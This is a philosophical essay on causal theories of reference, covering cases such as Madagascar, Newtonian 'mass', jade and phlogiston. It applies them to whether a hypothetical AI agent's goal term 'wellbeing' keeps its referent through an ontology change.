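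Many events have features that depend on what happens later. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat singing, but only because a new style developed from them. Similarly, an utterance is an unintentional baptism if it turns out to be the first significant step towards an established practice of using the name for a certain thing. A practice is established when people routinely use the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions on that thing. Michaelson calls the view Futurism because it allows later events to help determine what an utterance refers to.

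To apply this, Michaelson simplifies the history and supposes that Dias called the island "Madagascar" on sight because of his map. That utterance began the present practice, so modern uses of the name lead back to a baptism of the island. But Dias was also continuing the old practice, so Michaelson prefers to say that Dias's utterance referred to the island relative to one practice and to the mainland relative to the other. Until the old practice dies out, or the speaker's attachment to it weakens enough, it may be hard to say without qualification what the utterance referred to.

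Michaelson's view describes the sailors better than Devitt's theory does. If old groundings outweigh new ones for a long time, Dias's crew would spend months exploring the island while saying false things about the mainland. On Michaelson's view, they can say true things about the island straight away. He also complains that Devitt and Evans both need a "voting scheme" that gives less weight to older uses and more to direct observation, and that neither specifies the weights.

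The defence answers Evans's objection, since a causal theorist who accepts it can agree that Madagascar is an island. But the theorist still has to do some weighing to decide how routine the new use must be before a practice is established, and when the old practice has ended. Michaelson admits that he can't say when the old practice has ended, and replies that anyone who thinks linguistic practices can die has the same problem. That is a fair defence of Futurism against its rivals, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an agent's term still refers to W, because that is the question Michaelson leaves open.

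Futurism also makes P2 harder to check. Suppose the wellbeing agent applies "wellbeing" for the first time to a pattern of activity in a reward circuit. It has either made a mistake about W or begun a practice with a different referent, depending on what it and others do later. Nobody could tell which at the time by studying the word's history.

Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, denies that there was a switch. In his view, Polo tried to join the sailors' practice, failed, and accidentally created a second name with the same spelling, just as "David" is one name for Hume and another for anybody else called David. If we count names this way, no name ever changes its referent. But the agent may still have stopped using the old name without noticing, and then its goal has a new target.

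### A toy count of groundings

An example with invented numbers shows how much the referent depends on the missing weights. Suppose a community has grounded a term 100 times in A, and from then on grounds it only in B, 10 times a year. If the term refers to whatever has the most groundings, A and B are tied at 100 after 10 years, and the next grounding in B switches the referent to B.

Suppose that recent groundings count for more. Each one loses 10% of its weight every year, and for simplicity all 100 groundings in A date from the start. After *t* years, A has a weight of 100 × 0.9^*t* and B has 100 × (1 − 0.9^*t*). A still leads 53 to 47 after six years, but B leads 52 to 48 after seven, so the switch comes during year 7. The table adds rules that weight groundings by importance.

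| Rule (illustrative) | When B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Every grounding counts once | just after year 10 |
| Groundings lose 10% of their weight each year | during year 7 |
| Groundings in B count three times, for instance because they are careful observations | during year 4 |
| Groundings in B count three times, and all groundings lose 10% a year | during year 3 |
| Groundings in A count twice, for instance because they established the term | just after year 20 |

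A simple majority rule also does not allow for Devitt's period of indeterminacy. If a term instead refers determinately to a thing only when that thing has at least two thirds of the term's groundings, the unweighted count makes the reference indeterminate between years 5 and 20.

All these rules allow a pattern of new groundings to eventually switch the referent, and the theory has no agreed way to choose between the rules. Michaelson points out that discounting old uses heavily makes names unstable, while discounting them lightly implies that sailors could misname an island for years. Herman Cappelen, whom López García discusses, doubts there is any "recipe for extracting meaning from use". A causal theorist can therefore say that a term's referent may switch and what would speed up the switch, but not whether it has already happened.

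### Who controls the switch

Conceptual engineers are philosophers who try to improve the meanings of words as well as analyse them, so it matters to them whether people can switch a term's referent on purpose. If meanings depend on history and the environment, it seems that nobody can change them just by deciding to. Cappelen accepts that we lack control over meaning but thinks we should keep trying anyway. *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (Koch 2018) argues that causal theories leave communities more control than this.

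Koch distinguishes control that one person can exercise with a single action from what he calls collective long-range control. A group has long-range control over a condition if enough of its members could, by a series of actions over a long period, make that condition sufficiently likely to come about. Humanity has this kind of control over its carbon emissions, although no individual or single act could cut them enough.

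Koch's main example is a version of Twin Earth. Mary arrives there in 1750, sees a lake of XYZ, and says that there is water on the planet. Her word still refers to H2O, so she is wrong. She settles there with other people from Earth, and for decades they all drink XYZ, wash in it and call it "water". When she says the same thing in old age, he judges that she is right, because her word now refers to XYZ.

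He explains this with Evans's and Devitt's theories, which were originally about names. Both the source of a speaker's information and the grounding of her thoughts are matters of degree. In Devitt's 1981 version, someone whose thoughts are 70% grounded in one thing and 30% in another refers partly to each, in those proportions. As more of Mary's information comes from XYZ, her reference shifts towards XYZ.

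In another version, the settlers discover the difference, agree that XYZ is not water, and decide to make "water" refer to XYZ. Scientists, doctors and parents all start using the word that way. Over the years, the information the settlers brought from Earth fades and the referent switches. A vote would not have switched the referent immediately, and Mary could not have switched it alone, because other people's talk would have kept giving her information about H2O.

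Koch's argument shows that a causal theory is compatible with deliberate changes of reference, provided that something like Evans's or Devitt's version is true. But it gives the settlers no way to tell when they have succeeded, because it depends on the same weights that nobody has supplied. The influence he describes can also work by accident, since a community that adopts an agent's new way of applying "wellbeing" could change what the word refers to without anyone deciding to. If the agent makes most of the community's applications of the word, it might make that change alone, though Koch thinks it normally takes a group.

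Koch also considers a case where new samples can't explain a change in reference. Sally Haslanger has proposed using "woman" for a social kind, roughly people oppressed on the basis of their sex. Nearly everyone in that kind is also in the biological one, so pointing at more people would not change which kind the word refers to. But a grounding also needs a description to settle which of a sample's kinds the speaker means, and Koch, following Devitt and Kim Sterelny, argues that changing such descriptions could change the referent.

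This raises a difficulty for P2, because an ontology change brings new descriptions. The agent could keep applying "wellbeing" to the same people but ground the word in a different property of theirs. Its history would then have changed in a way that matters, although an observer who compared lists of its applications would see no difference.

### When thickness protects a referent

Old groundings protect a referent best when people keep adding to them. Suppose that in the toy example the community grounds the term 10 times a year in A and 10 times a year in B. On the simple count, A stays 100 groundings ahead. With the 10% discount, A's weight stays at 100 while B's climbs towards 100 without reaching it. If people lose contact with A, its old groundings only delay the switch to B, and the weights determine how long.

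Variety protects a referent if it lets people notice mistakes. The older villagers could have told the others that the hermit was not Turnip, but nobody could correct the name "Jack" once all its users had learned it from the same mix-up. A term with a long history can still switch referents quickly if all its new groundings depend on one instrument or one set of categories, because an error there redirects them all. Frequent use then speeds up the switch by producing more groundings in the wrong thing each year.

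The wellbeing agent could end up in either position. If it keeps learning from how people in many different circumstances apply "wellbeing" to their own lives, its new science can add information about W without changing what the word refers to. If it relies only on a brain scanner and people gradually defer to the results, centuries of earlier use may not keep the word referring to W for long. P2 is true only if the agent's later applications continue to ground the term mostly in W, under descriptions that pick out the same property as before, which an ontology change doesn't guarantee.

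## Indeterminate reference

P3 requires a term's history to lead to exactly one thing. A term has indeterminate reference when its history leads to several things and doesn't determine which of them it refers to. This can happen even with a thick causal chain, because all the candidates may be present in every sample to which anyone has applied the word.

### The qua problem

Suppose someone points at a tiger and introduces the word "tiger" for that kind of thing. The tiger is also a mammal and an animal, so the speaker is in causal contact with a member of all three kinds. Contact alone cannot explain why the word refers to tigers rather than to all mammals, and pointing at more tigers does not help, since they are all mammals too. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made this difficulty well known as the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"). A causal theorist has to explain what makes it true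 that the speaker named the sample as a tiger and not as a mammal.

Proper names raise the same difficulty. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, imagines someone naming a kitten "Felix" and asks why the name does not stand for the cat minus its hair, or for the cat during one short stretch of its life.

Nobody seriously doubts that "tiger" refers to tigers. If the word's causal history alone does not determine its reference, some other factor must help, and a change in the agent's ontology might affect that factor.

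It is unclear what "jade" refers to on Putnam's account. Chinese craftsmen carved the mineral nephrite for thousands of years. In the eighteenth century a similar green stone began to arrive from Burma in large amounts, and people called it jade as well. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the Burmese stone was a different mineral, which he named jadeite. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. On Putnam's account "jade" should refer to whatever has the same nature as the samples, but by 1863 the samples included two minerals with different natures.

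Jewellers now count both minerals as jade. They could instead have said that the Burmese stone only looked like jade, as people say of fool's gold, without contradicting Damour's findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* separates the question of what natural kinds are from how kind terms refer, and notes that answering one does not determine the answer to the other. Chemistry showed that there were two minerals but did not settle which of them "jade" had referred to.

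### Newtonian mass

Hartry Field found a similar case at the centre of physics. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), he asked what physicists before Einstein had referred to as "mass". Relativity offers two candidates. A body's proper mass, or rest mass, stays the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and this grows with speed. For a body with proper mass *m* and speed *v*, the relativistic mass *M* is

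*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. The two are equal for a body at rest and almost equal at everyday speeds. At 30 metres a second, the relativistic mass of a one-tonne car exceeds its proper mass by about five billionths of a gram. No Newtonian could have measured that, so whatever they weighed was, as far as they could tell, equally good as a sample of either quantity.

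Newtonian theory also does not determine whether "mass" referred to relativistic mass or proper mass. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. For example, a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Its momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of a kilogram times the speed of light, whereas proper mass times velocity gives only 0.6.

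Field concluded that no fact settles which of the two quantities the Newtonians meant by "mass". In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the word partially referred to both. Field calls this "partial denotation", which occurs when a term's use and history connect it to several things without singling one out.

We can evaluate a sentence containing a term with several candidate referents by treating each candidate in turn as the term's only referent. The sentence is true if it comes out true every time, false if it comes out false every time, and otherwise neither.

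| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is relativistic mass | If "mass" is proper mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum. | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | true | false | neither |

Oddly, the rule can make a sentence false when neither half of it is false. "Momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass does not depend on its speed" is false on both readings, so it is simply false, although each half is true on one reading. This reasonably describes the Newtonians' mistake, which was to attribute the features of two quantities to one.

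Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, cites Field's case as an example of moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common. He thinks such indeterminacy plainly exists. Moderate indeterminacy is less damaging than reference failure, because the Newtonians were still talking about real quantities and much of what they said was true.

Physicists have since largely settled on one use of the word "mass". Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been falling out of use for about fifteen years and that "mass" alone increasingly meant proper mass. The arguments he describes are about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners, and both sides could agree on the value of both quantities for every body. Einstein's advice in a 1948 letter was also about wording, since he thought it better not to speak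 of the mass *M* of a moving body. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, argues that a well-known English translation of the letter wrongly has Einstein recommending that physicists "introduce no other mass than" rest mass.

This makes the choice a decision rather than a discovery. Physicists could have kept "mass" for the relativistic quantity without being wrong about what Newton was referring to, whereas chemists who announced that the liquid in our rivers was XYZ would have been wrong about water.

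The physicist Matt Strassler objects to relativistic mass because force does not always equal relativistic mass times acceleration. But force does not always equal proper mass times acceleration either, so his objection is not evidence about what Newtonians referred to by "mass", though it may be a good reason to stop using relativistic mass.

A better argument for proper mass comes from the four-dimensional formulation of relativity, in which a body's four-momentum is its proper mass times its four-velocity (its velocity through spacetime). Proper mass then satisfies a version of both Newtonian beliefs. But this helps only if the Newtonians' "velocity" and "momentum" referred to the four-dimensional quantities. Nothing in their usage favours that reading, so the argument just moves the indeterminacy from "mass" to those two words.

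Suppose an agent wants to increase a body's mass and then learns relativity. Accelerating the body would raise its relativistic mass but leave its proper mass unchanged. The history of the agent's goal term does not determine whether that counts as success. The agent can choose one of the two quantities, but its goal will then be more definite than the one it started with.

### Adding a description to the grounding

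Devitt and Sterelny respond to the qua problem with a hybrid theory. They suggest that a speaker who grounds a term must think of the sample under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". If the sample is a tiger and the speaker means to name a species of animal, the term does not refer to the tiger's stripes or to mammals, because neither is a species. The description need not single out tigers, since causal contact with the sample determines which species the term names.

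Papic calls such theories a "bitter compromise" for many who hold them. One reason is that people can be wrong about the category too. Kripke held that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats. If the description "species of animal" had helped fix the reference of "cat", the word would never have referred to those creatures. Another reason is that "animal" must also have got its referent somehow. Lewis points out more generally that descriptions can add new terms to a language whose words already refer, but cannot explain how the first words came to refer.

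Max Deutsch has argued that the qua problem is an illusion. On his view, no description is needed to pick out the relevant property, because causation already selects some properties over others. When someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the heat breaks it, not the acidity. In the same way, when Adam meets an elephant in the forest and names it, he does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud.

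Papic replies that causation does not select just one property. She assumes that a property is causally relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. Adam would not have named the animal if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, yet "elephant" does not refer to a size or a place. And if Adam had planned to name whatever animal he saw next, its being an elephant would have made no difference. Deutsch does not give an account of causal relevance, so he could look for a stricter one, but Papic shows that the ordinary notion is not enough.

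A more promising causal proposal uses what Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a super-explanatory property, one that explains a kind's other typical features and why they occur together. Being a tiger explains an animal's stripes, size and way of hunting, while being a mammal explains much less. A causal theorist can say that "tiger" refers to whatever property explains most of what the namer perceived, even if the namer has no idea what a species is. This works well for tigers but not for jade, where one mineral structure explains the features of some samples and a different one explains those of others, or for mass, where both quantities explain the Newtonians' observations equally well.

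### Stanford and Kitcher's refinement

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) proposed a more detailed, five-step account for natural kind terms, in which the things a community refuses to call by a word matter as much as the things it applies the word to.

1. The community has a range of samples, things to which it applies the term.
2. It also has a range of foils, things to which it refuses to apply the term.
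3. It has a list of properties that its members can use to sort things. Every sample has all of these properties, and every foil lacks at least one.
4. Each of these properties, in each sample, has a total cause, which is everything that helps to produce it.
5. The term refers to all the things that share a certain inner constitution, namely the one that forms part of all these total causes and that none of the foils has.

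Lake water is liquid because of both its molecules and the temperature and pressure. If "water" referred only to things with that total cause, ice would not be water. Temperature and pressure are not part of the water's inner constitution, so the common part of the cause excludes them and leaves H2O.

The account also explains why "tiger" does not cover all mammals. Tigers share whatever inner constitution all mammals have, but so do lions and deer, which are foils. Foils exclude kinds that are too broad, but not kinds that are too narrow. If all the samples came from India, any inner feature peculiar to Indian tigers would also qualify, whereas adding Siberian samples would exclude it. Varied groundings can therefore make a term's reference more determinate, provided that its history also includes varied refusals to use the word.

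Stanford and Kitcher say that speakers conjecture that the samples share some such underlying property, and acknowledge that this conjecture could be wrong. It seems wrong for jade if the samples include both nephrite and jadeite. Both minerals contain silicon and oxygen, but so does quartz, and if quartz is a foil, this shared ingredient does not count. The account may then leave "jade" with no referent, though people use the word without difficulty. For mass there were no useful foils, because Newtonians never knowingly handled a body that had one of the two quantities and lacked the other.

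This account relies on modest descriptions, such as that water is clear and boils when heated. Chemists could keep believing these even if they replaced their whole theory of what water is made of. But if people changed the list of properties, or reclassified some samples as foils, the common constitution could be different, and the word would then refer to something else.

### Naturalness

Lewis suggested a constraint that does not come from speakers, in reply to an argument of Putnam's that threatens far more indeterminacy than Field's. Suppose the only requirement on what our words refer to is that our theory of the world come out true. Then almost any consistent theory can be made true of almost any world that contains enough things, by assigning suitable referents to the theory's words. There will be countless ways to do this, and nothing will make one assignment correct rather than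 another.

In Lewis's view, most of these assignments fail because they use unnatural classes of things. Silver things share a real similarity, unlike the members of a class containing his left shoe, a nearby sparrow and the coffee in his cup. The fundamental physical properties are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of the speakers' theory.

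Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism. *Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence that Lewis endorsed it, and that his account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says only that he is "inclined to favour" such a constraint, so it is safer to judge the proposal on its merits than on his authority.

Naturalness can determine reference only with help from descriptions. Someone who points at a tiger is in contact with its mass and electric charge, which are far more natural than the property of being a tiger. If naturalness alone determined reference, "tiger" might refer to everything that has mass. It doesn't, because hardly anything people believe about tigers is true of things with mass in general.

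Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidate A satisfies 90% of what speakers believe about a term's referent and scores 0.4 for naturalness, while candidate B satisfies 70% and scores 0.8. If naturalness has weight *w* and fit has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 0.9 − 0.5*w* and B's is 0.7 + 0.1*w*, so B scores higher when *w* is more than a third. Lewis says that the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague. If any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 is acceptable, the term's reference is indeterminate. Now suppose that a new theory reduces A's fit to 70%. B then scores higher at every weight above zero, so the term now refers to B, although its history and the naturalness of both candidates are unchanged.

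Naturalness does not clearly settle Field's case. Proper mass seems more natural than relativistic mass because it does not depend on how the observer is moving. But relativistic mass is energy in different units, and energy is hardly an artificial quantity. Lewis himself left the case as indeterminate.

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, doubts that naturalness does much to determine reference independently of what speakers think. "Gold" refers to the element rather than to a class that also includes fool's gold, but speakers also came to that judgment once they knew the facts. "Weight" seems less drawn to natural properties, since otherwise it would presumably refer to mass. This suggests that naturalness matters when it is part of the speakers' own idea of the referent. If it could override their informed judgments, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle,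 and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers allows that naturalness may settle cases where speakers are irrational or have no view.

I find no easy escape here for the causal theorist.

If Chalmers is right, appeals to naturalness mostly reintroduce descriptive content. An agent could then change what its word "wellbeing" refers to by ceasing to think of wellbeing as a single natural kind. Philosophers who want naturalness to fix the reference of moral terms, whatever people believe about morality, need the stronger view of naturalness that he rejects.

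### Which descriptions can change the target

P3 is false of the Newtonians' "mass" and doubtful for "jade". It may be true of "tiger", but if a description helps to make it true, then history alone does not fix what "tiger" refers to. The preservation argument works only if history alone fixes reference, because "fixes" has to be read that way in P1 and P4.

How much this matters depends on when the description helps fix the referent. If it helps only at the original grounding, later changes of belief don't change the referent, as with "Neptune". If each new grounding brings its own description, as Devitt's theory allows, a revised description can gradually change what the term refers to. On Lewis's proposal, the speakers' whole current theory helps fix the referent, so a revision could change it at once.

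The repairs also suggest that a term's reference is at risk when an agent revises the general category of the referent or the features by which people sort samples from foils. New beliefs about the referent's hidden nature are usually safe, because the hybrid theory and Stanford and Kitcher's account both leave that nature for science to discover. For example, the wellbeing agent can learn that pleasant feelings depend on unfamiliar neural processes and still refer to W. But if it stops treating wellbeing as a condition of a person and starts treating it as a property of circuits, it may ground later uses of the term in something other than W.

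Papineau (1996) observes in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. He argues that this imprecision is normally harmless because it leaves no doubt about what the terms refer to. That is reassuring when a term has only one plausible referent. But before Einstein nobody had reason to think that "mass" had two, and an agent that has not yet adopted its new science cannot rule out discovering the same about "wellbeing".

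The agent's goal can still be preserved in a weaker sense. Suppose that "wellbeing" partially denotes the same two things before and after the change. By Field's rule, one plan promotes wellbeing more than another if it does so on both readings. The agent can still rank many plans this way, and for those plans its goal is unchanged. Where the readings disagree, its goal does not rank the plans, and the history of the word does not help it choose.

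## Reference failure

P3 also requires a term's history to lead to at least one thing. "Mass" had two candidate referents, but some terms from discarded theories seem to have none. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which chemists today think does not exist. If "wellbeing" also has no referent, the agent's goal has no target.

On a causal theory, the ontology change would not cause the reference failure. If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, it already referred to nothing when chemists used it confidently, and later chemists only discovered this. P1 and P2 could therefore be true of the wellbeing agent even if its goal never had a target.

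Four other terms are useful for comparison. Antoine Lavoisier, who did most to displace phlogiston, explained heat by caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was waves in an invisible medium, the luminiferous ether. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1859 Le Verrier explained this by an unseen planet closer to the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan. Courts in early modern Europe executed tens of thousands of people as witches, in the belief that the devil had given them magical powers.

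### Ways of referring to nothing

A term may fail to refer because nothing caused its original use. Kripke thought "Jack the Ripper" might stand for whoever committed a certain series of murders. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, points out that the name would then refer to nobody if the deaths had all been accidents. But the deaths would still have caused people to use the name.

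Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, objects to Devitt's claim that a term is empty when no aspect of reality prompted its use. Some aspect of reality always prompts the use of a theoretical term, so the condition, taken literally, is never met. Devitt suggested in conversation that a term is empty when no "appropriate" aspect prompted its use. Cummiskey replies that this revision is uninformative without an account of what makes an aspect appropriate.

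A term can also fail to refer because its causes are too mixed. If a different person had committed each murder, "Jack the Ripper" would again refer to nobody, although every victim would have had a killer. Kind terms can fail in the same way when their samples have no common nature. But people kept using "jade" for two minerals, so a term with mixed causes can be indeterminate or cover several things without being empty. Failure is more plausible when the causes are numerous and unrelated, though nobody has said how many are needed.

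"Phlogiston" has a different problem. Burning has one main chemical explanation, combination with oxygen, but chemists treated it as essential to phlogiston that it left the burning body, and oxygen joins the body instead. The usual evidence for this, which Hasok Chang discusses in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, comes from weighing the products of the reaction. This condition for failure requires a distinction between what users of a term treat as essential and what they merely believe, which Papineau could not find.

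A broken link in the causal chain can leave a speaker's word without a referent even though the thing exists. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) compares a speaker to a parrot if they utter a word with no general intention to use it as others do. This failure affects only that speaker, who can repair it by starting to use the word with that intention. In an artificial agent, it would be a problem for P5, since the agent's term would not belong to the human history of its use.

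All five terms passed from speaker to speaker in the ordinary way, so none failed through a break in the chain of communication. "Caloric" and "ether" failed in a similar way to "phlogiston". The motion of molecules produces the effects that Lavoisier attributed to caloric, but it is not a fluid, and the electromagnetic field carries light but is not a mechanical medium. "Vulcan" was meant to name a planet that caused the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, but general relativity explains this by the curvature of spacetime near the Sun. "Witch" meets two conditions for reference failure. The illnesses, failed harvests and quarrels that led to accusations had no common cause, and none of the accused had the powers that their accusers thought essential to a witch.

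### The charge that reference is too easy

Suppose a chemist introduces "phlogiston" as a name for whatever causes burning. On a pure causal theory, in which descriptions play no further part, the word refers to oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" is true. By the same reasoning, "caloric", "ether" and "Vulcan" also refer. Cummiskey objects that if theoretical terms cannot fail to refer, it is trivial to claim that the terms of a mature science refer. Berent Enç, Robert Nola and Stathis Psillos have made similar objections.

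The uses of "heat" and "caloric" both trace back to the motion of molecules, yet physicists hold that heat exists and caloric does not. Causes alone cannot explain this difference. A better explanation is that people could learn that heat is not a fluid and keep using the word, whereas Lavoisier introduced "caloric" specifically as the name of a fluid.

Raatikainen replies that no leading causal theorist held the pure theory. Kripke held that people can introduce a name by description alone, as with "Neptune", and if nothing fits the description, the name is empty from the start. On this view, "phlogiston" could mean roughly "the substance emitted in combustion".

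The reply protects Kripke's theory but weakens the preservation argument. Whether a goal term refers may now depend on the description people used to introduce it, and a new ontology can reveal that nothing ever fitted that description. The pure theory would have guaranteed the wellbeing agent a target, but the guarantee would be of little use, because the target would be whatever prompted people to talk about wellbeing, even if it had nothing to do with what they cared about.

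### Priestley's "dephlogisticated air"

In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected the gas it gave off, which we now call oxygen. He reported that it was five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that air without phlogiston could absorb more of it from burning things. His reports seem to be about something, even though nothing fits the description in the name.

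Kitcher's solution is that the name referred on some occasions but not others. Bishop and Stich (1998) explain in *The Flight to Reference* that he distinguishes three ways an utterance can get its referent. In the descriptive mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a description. In the baptismal mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out something present, such as the gas in a jar. In the conformist mode, the speaker intends to follow other people's usage or their own earlier usage, and the referent depends on how that chain of usage began.

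Priestley referred to oxygen when he used "dephlogisticated air" for the gas that he and his mice had breathed, but he referred to nothing when he used it for what remains after air loses phlogiston, the substance supposedly emitted in burning.

Kitcher defines a term's reference potential as the full range of ways in which a community's utterances of the term get their referents. It can change while the referent stays the same. For example, people first fixed the reference of "acid" by labelling samples, and later could also do so by describing acids as compounds that can supply hydrogen ions. To find out what a particular utterance referred to, Kitcher looks for the hypothesis that best explains why the speaker said it. Scientists usually intend to refer to what others refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. When these intentions conflict, different ones may prevail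 on different occasions.

It can be hard to tell which intention prevailed. Priestley thought the gas in his jar was the gas his theory described, so he had no reason to choose between the two intentions. Asking what he would have said if he had learned that the gases were different may not settle this, because he may have had no settled answer, and it is unclear why his answer would determine what he had referred to before.

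Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, strengthens the distinction with an example from Donnellan. Someone at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The question is about that man even if his glass contains water. The chairman of a teetotallers' union asks the same question after only hearing that a man is drinking a martini at their meeting. If nobody there is drinking one, his question is about nobody. Hao concludes that Priestley was like the chairman before isolating the gas, and like the person at the party whenever he described his experiments. Other utterances may still be ambiguous.

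Kitcher's account suggests that an agent's reports could refer even if its goal had no target. When the wellbeing agent says that the wellbeing of a patient in front of it has improved, it may be referring to a real condition of that patient. But its goal also concerns people it has never met, so it cannot pick out the target by pointing to a sample. If it uses the description "pleasant feelings" instead, the word "wellbeing" may refer to something in the reports and to nothing in the goal. If it defers to its teachers, the goal has a target only if they referred to something.

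### Hybrid theories

Putnam tried to use the benefit of the doubt to explain why Bohr's "electron" refers but "phlogiston" doesn't. When a description that introduces a term is false, he says, we should assume that the speakers would have accepted reasonable corrections to it. Bohr did correct his description of electrons. But Putnam thought it would be unreasonable to turn a description of phlogiston into one of oxygen. Hao agrees with both verdicts but objects that Putnam gives no test of which corrections are reasonable.

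Nola's hybrid theory requires a term's referent to cause the phenomena in a specified way, not just to cause them. In Hao's summary, scientists who introduce a term *T* believe that all *T* have a power *P* that causes phenomena *O* in circumstances *C*. Chemists believed that phlogiston had the power to cause combustion by escaping from a body, and nothing has that power.

Psillos defends a similar view in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). A term introduced to explain certain phenomena refers to *x* if and only if

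*x* causes the phenomena, and *D*(*x*),

where *D* describes how *x* is supposed to bring them about. Oxygen meets the first requirement for "phlogiston" and not the second. (Lewis and Kroon's causal descriptivism is a different view, since their description concerns how the referent is responsible for uses of the word.)

The table below applies the three kinds of theory to the five terms. The pure theory here allows any suitable cause to be the referent, and the descriptivist theory requires the referent to fit the description closely.

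| Term | Pure causal theory | Descriptivist theory | Hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phlogiston" | oxygen | nothing | nothing, because oxygen does not escape from burning bodies |
| "caloric" | the motion of molecules | nothing | nothing, if *D* includes being a fluid |
| "ether" | the electromagnetic field | nothing | disputed |
| "Vulcan" | the curvature of spacetime near the Sun | nothing | nothing, if *D* includes being a planet |
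| "witch" | the accused, or nothing if they must share a distinctive nature | nothing | nothing, because nobody has the powers |

Psillos holds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, because both play the same causal role in the propagation of light, are continuous and store its energy. In *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, Rivat (2025) follows Steven French in objecting that Maxwell's ether also had a mechanical nature and was made of molecules, neither of which is true of the field. Whether "ether" referred to the field therefore depends on how much *D* contains, which Psillos recognises as the most serious problem for his view. If *D* contains too much, probably nothing satisfies it, and the term will not keep its referent when the theory changes. If it contains too little, reference becomes too easy again, or several things satisfy *D*.

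A theory can get much right even if one of its terms is empty. James Ladyman argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial structural continuities between phlogiston theory and oxygen theory, and between the caloric theory and the kinetic theory of heat. For example, chemists could replace "gives up phlogiston" with "combines with oxygen" and keep many of their predictions. Ladyman concludes that successful reference is not the key to scientific realism. The preservation argument still requires successful reference, because it needs the agent's term to have a target.

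### Experimental conditions

Psillos trusts scientists to put enough into *D* to identify the referent, but not so much that the term cannot keep its referent when the theory changes. Hao doubts they always manage this. Early physicists firmly believed that electrons have a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics denies. If that belief is part of *D*, their word "electron" referred to nothing.

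Hao solves this by adding the experimental conditions to *D*, which then has two parts. One lists the causal properties that scientists attributed to the referent, and the other covers the apparatus, its surroundings, and how to make it work. Early twentieth-century physicists could not know how later theories would limit theirs, but they knew how to build a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Anyone who follows their instructions today will detect electrons.

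Some rough numbers show why these conditions help. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires that

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*/2,

where Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the uncertainties in position and momentum, and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. If a track locates an electron to within 0.1 mm, the uncertainty in its momentum can be as small as 5 × 10⁻³¹ kg m/s. An electron from radioactive decay might have a momentum of 5 × 10⁻²² kg m/s, a billion times larger. In that apparatus, the electron therefore behaves as if both quantities were definite, and Hao counts the old description as true under those conditions.

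The same approach works for Priestley's gas. His method of making it, together with how well it supported breathing and burning, singled out oxygen even though his explanation was wrong. A reliable method is not enough by itself. Phlogiston theorists could also produce combustion at will, but nothing had the causal properties they attributed to phlogiston, no matter how carefully they described the conditions.

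Hao's theory fits P1, because the description matters only when somebody fixes the reference, not when later speakers borrow it. Two terms introduced in different ways can also have the same referent, as "electron" and "beta particle" do.

The weak point is Hao's claim that a property can be true of something if the thing appears to have it under specified conditions. Flames look like something escaping from a log, so a defender of phlogiston might make the same argument. Hao can answer that the electron's behaviour in a cloud chamber fits the old description once we ignore negligible effects, whereas the weight that a metal gains in burning is not negligible. But only later physics showed that the quantum effects were negligible in the cloud chamber, so someone who has only the old theory may be unable to tell whether its false claims are harmless.

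### Judging a theory still in use

Rivat wants a test of reference that scientists can apply while their theory is still in use. They cannot rely on their best current theory or their own confidence, because either may turn out to be mistaken. They also cannot assume that an entity is real because their explanations seem to need it, since the next theory may explain the same phenomena without it. Cummiskey holds that a metaphor often guides the introduction of a theoretical term, and that the term refers if later research finds a cause roughly like what the metaphor implies. His solution does not provide the test Rivat wants, because scientists would have to wait for that research before they could apply it.

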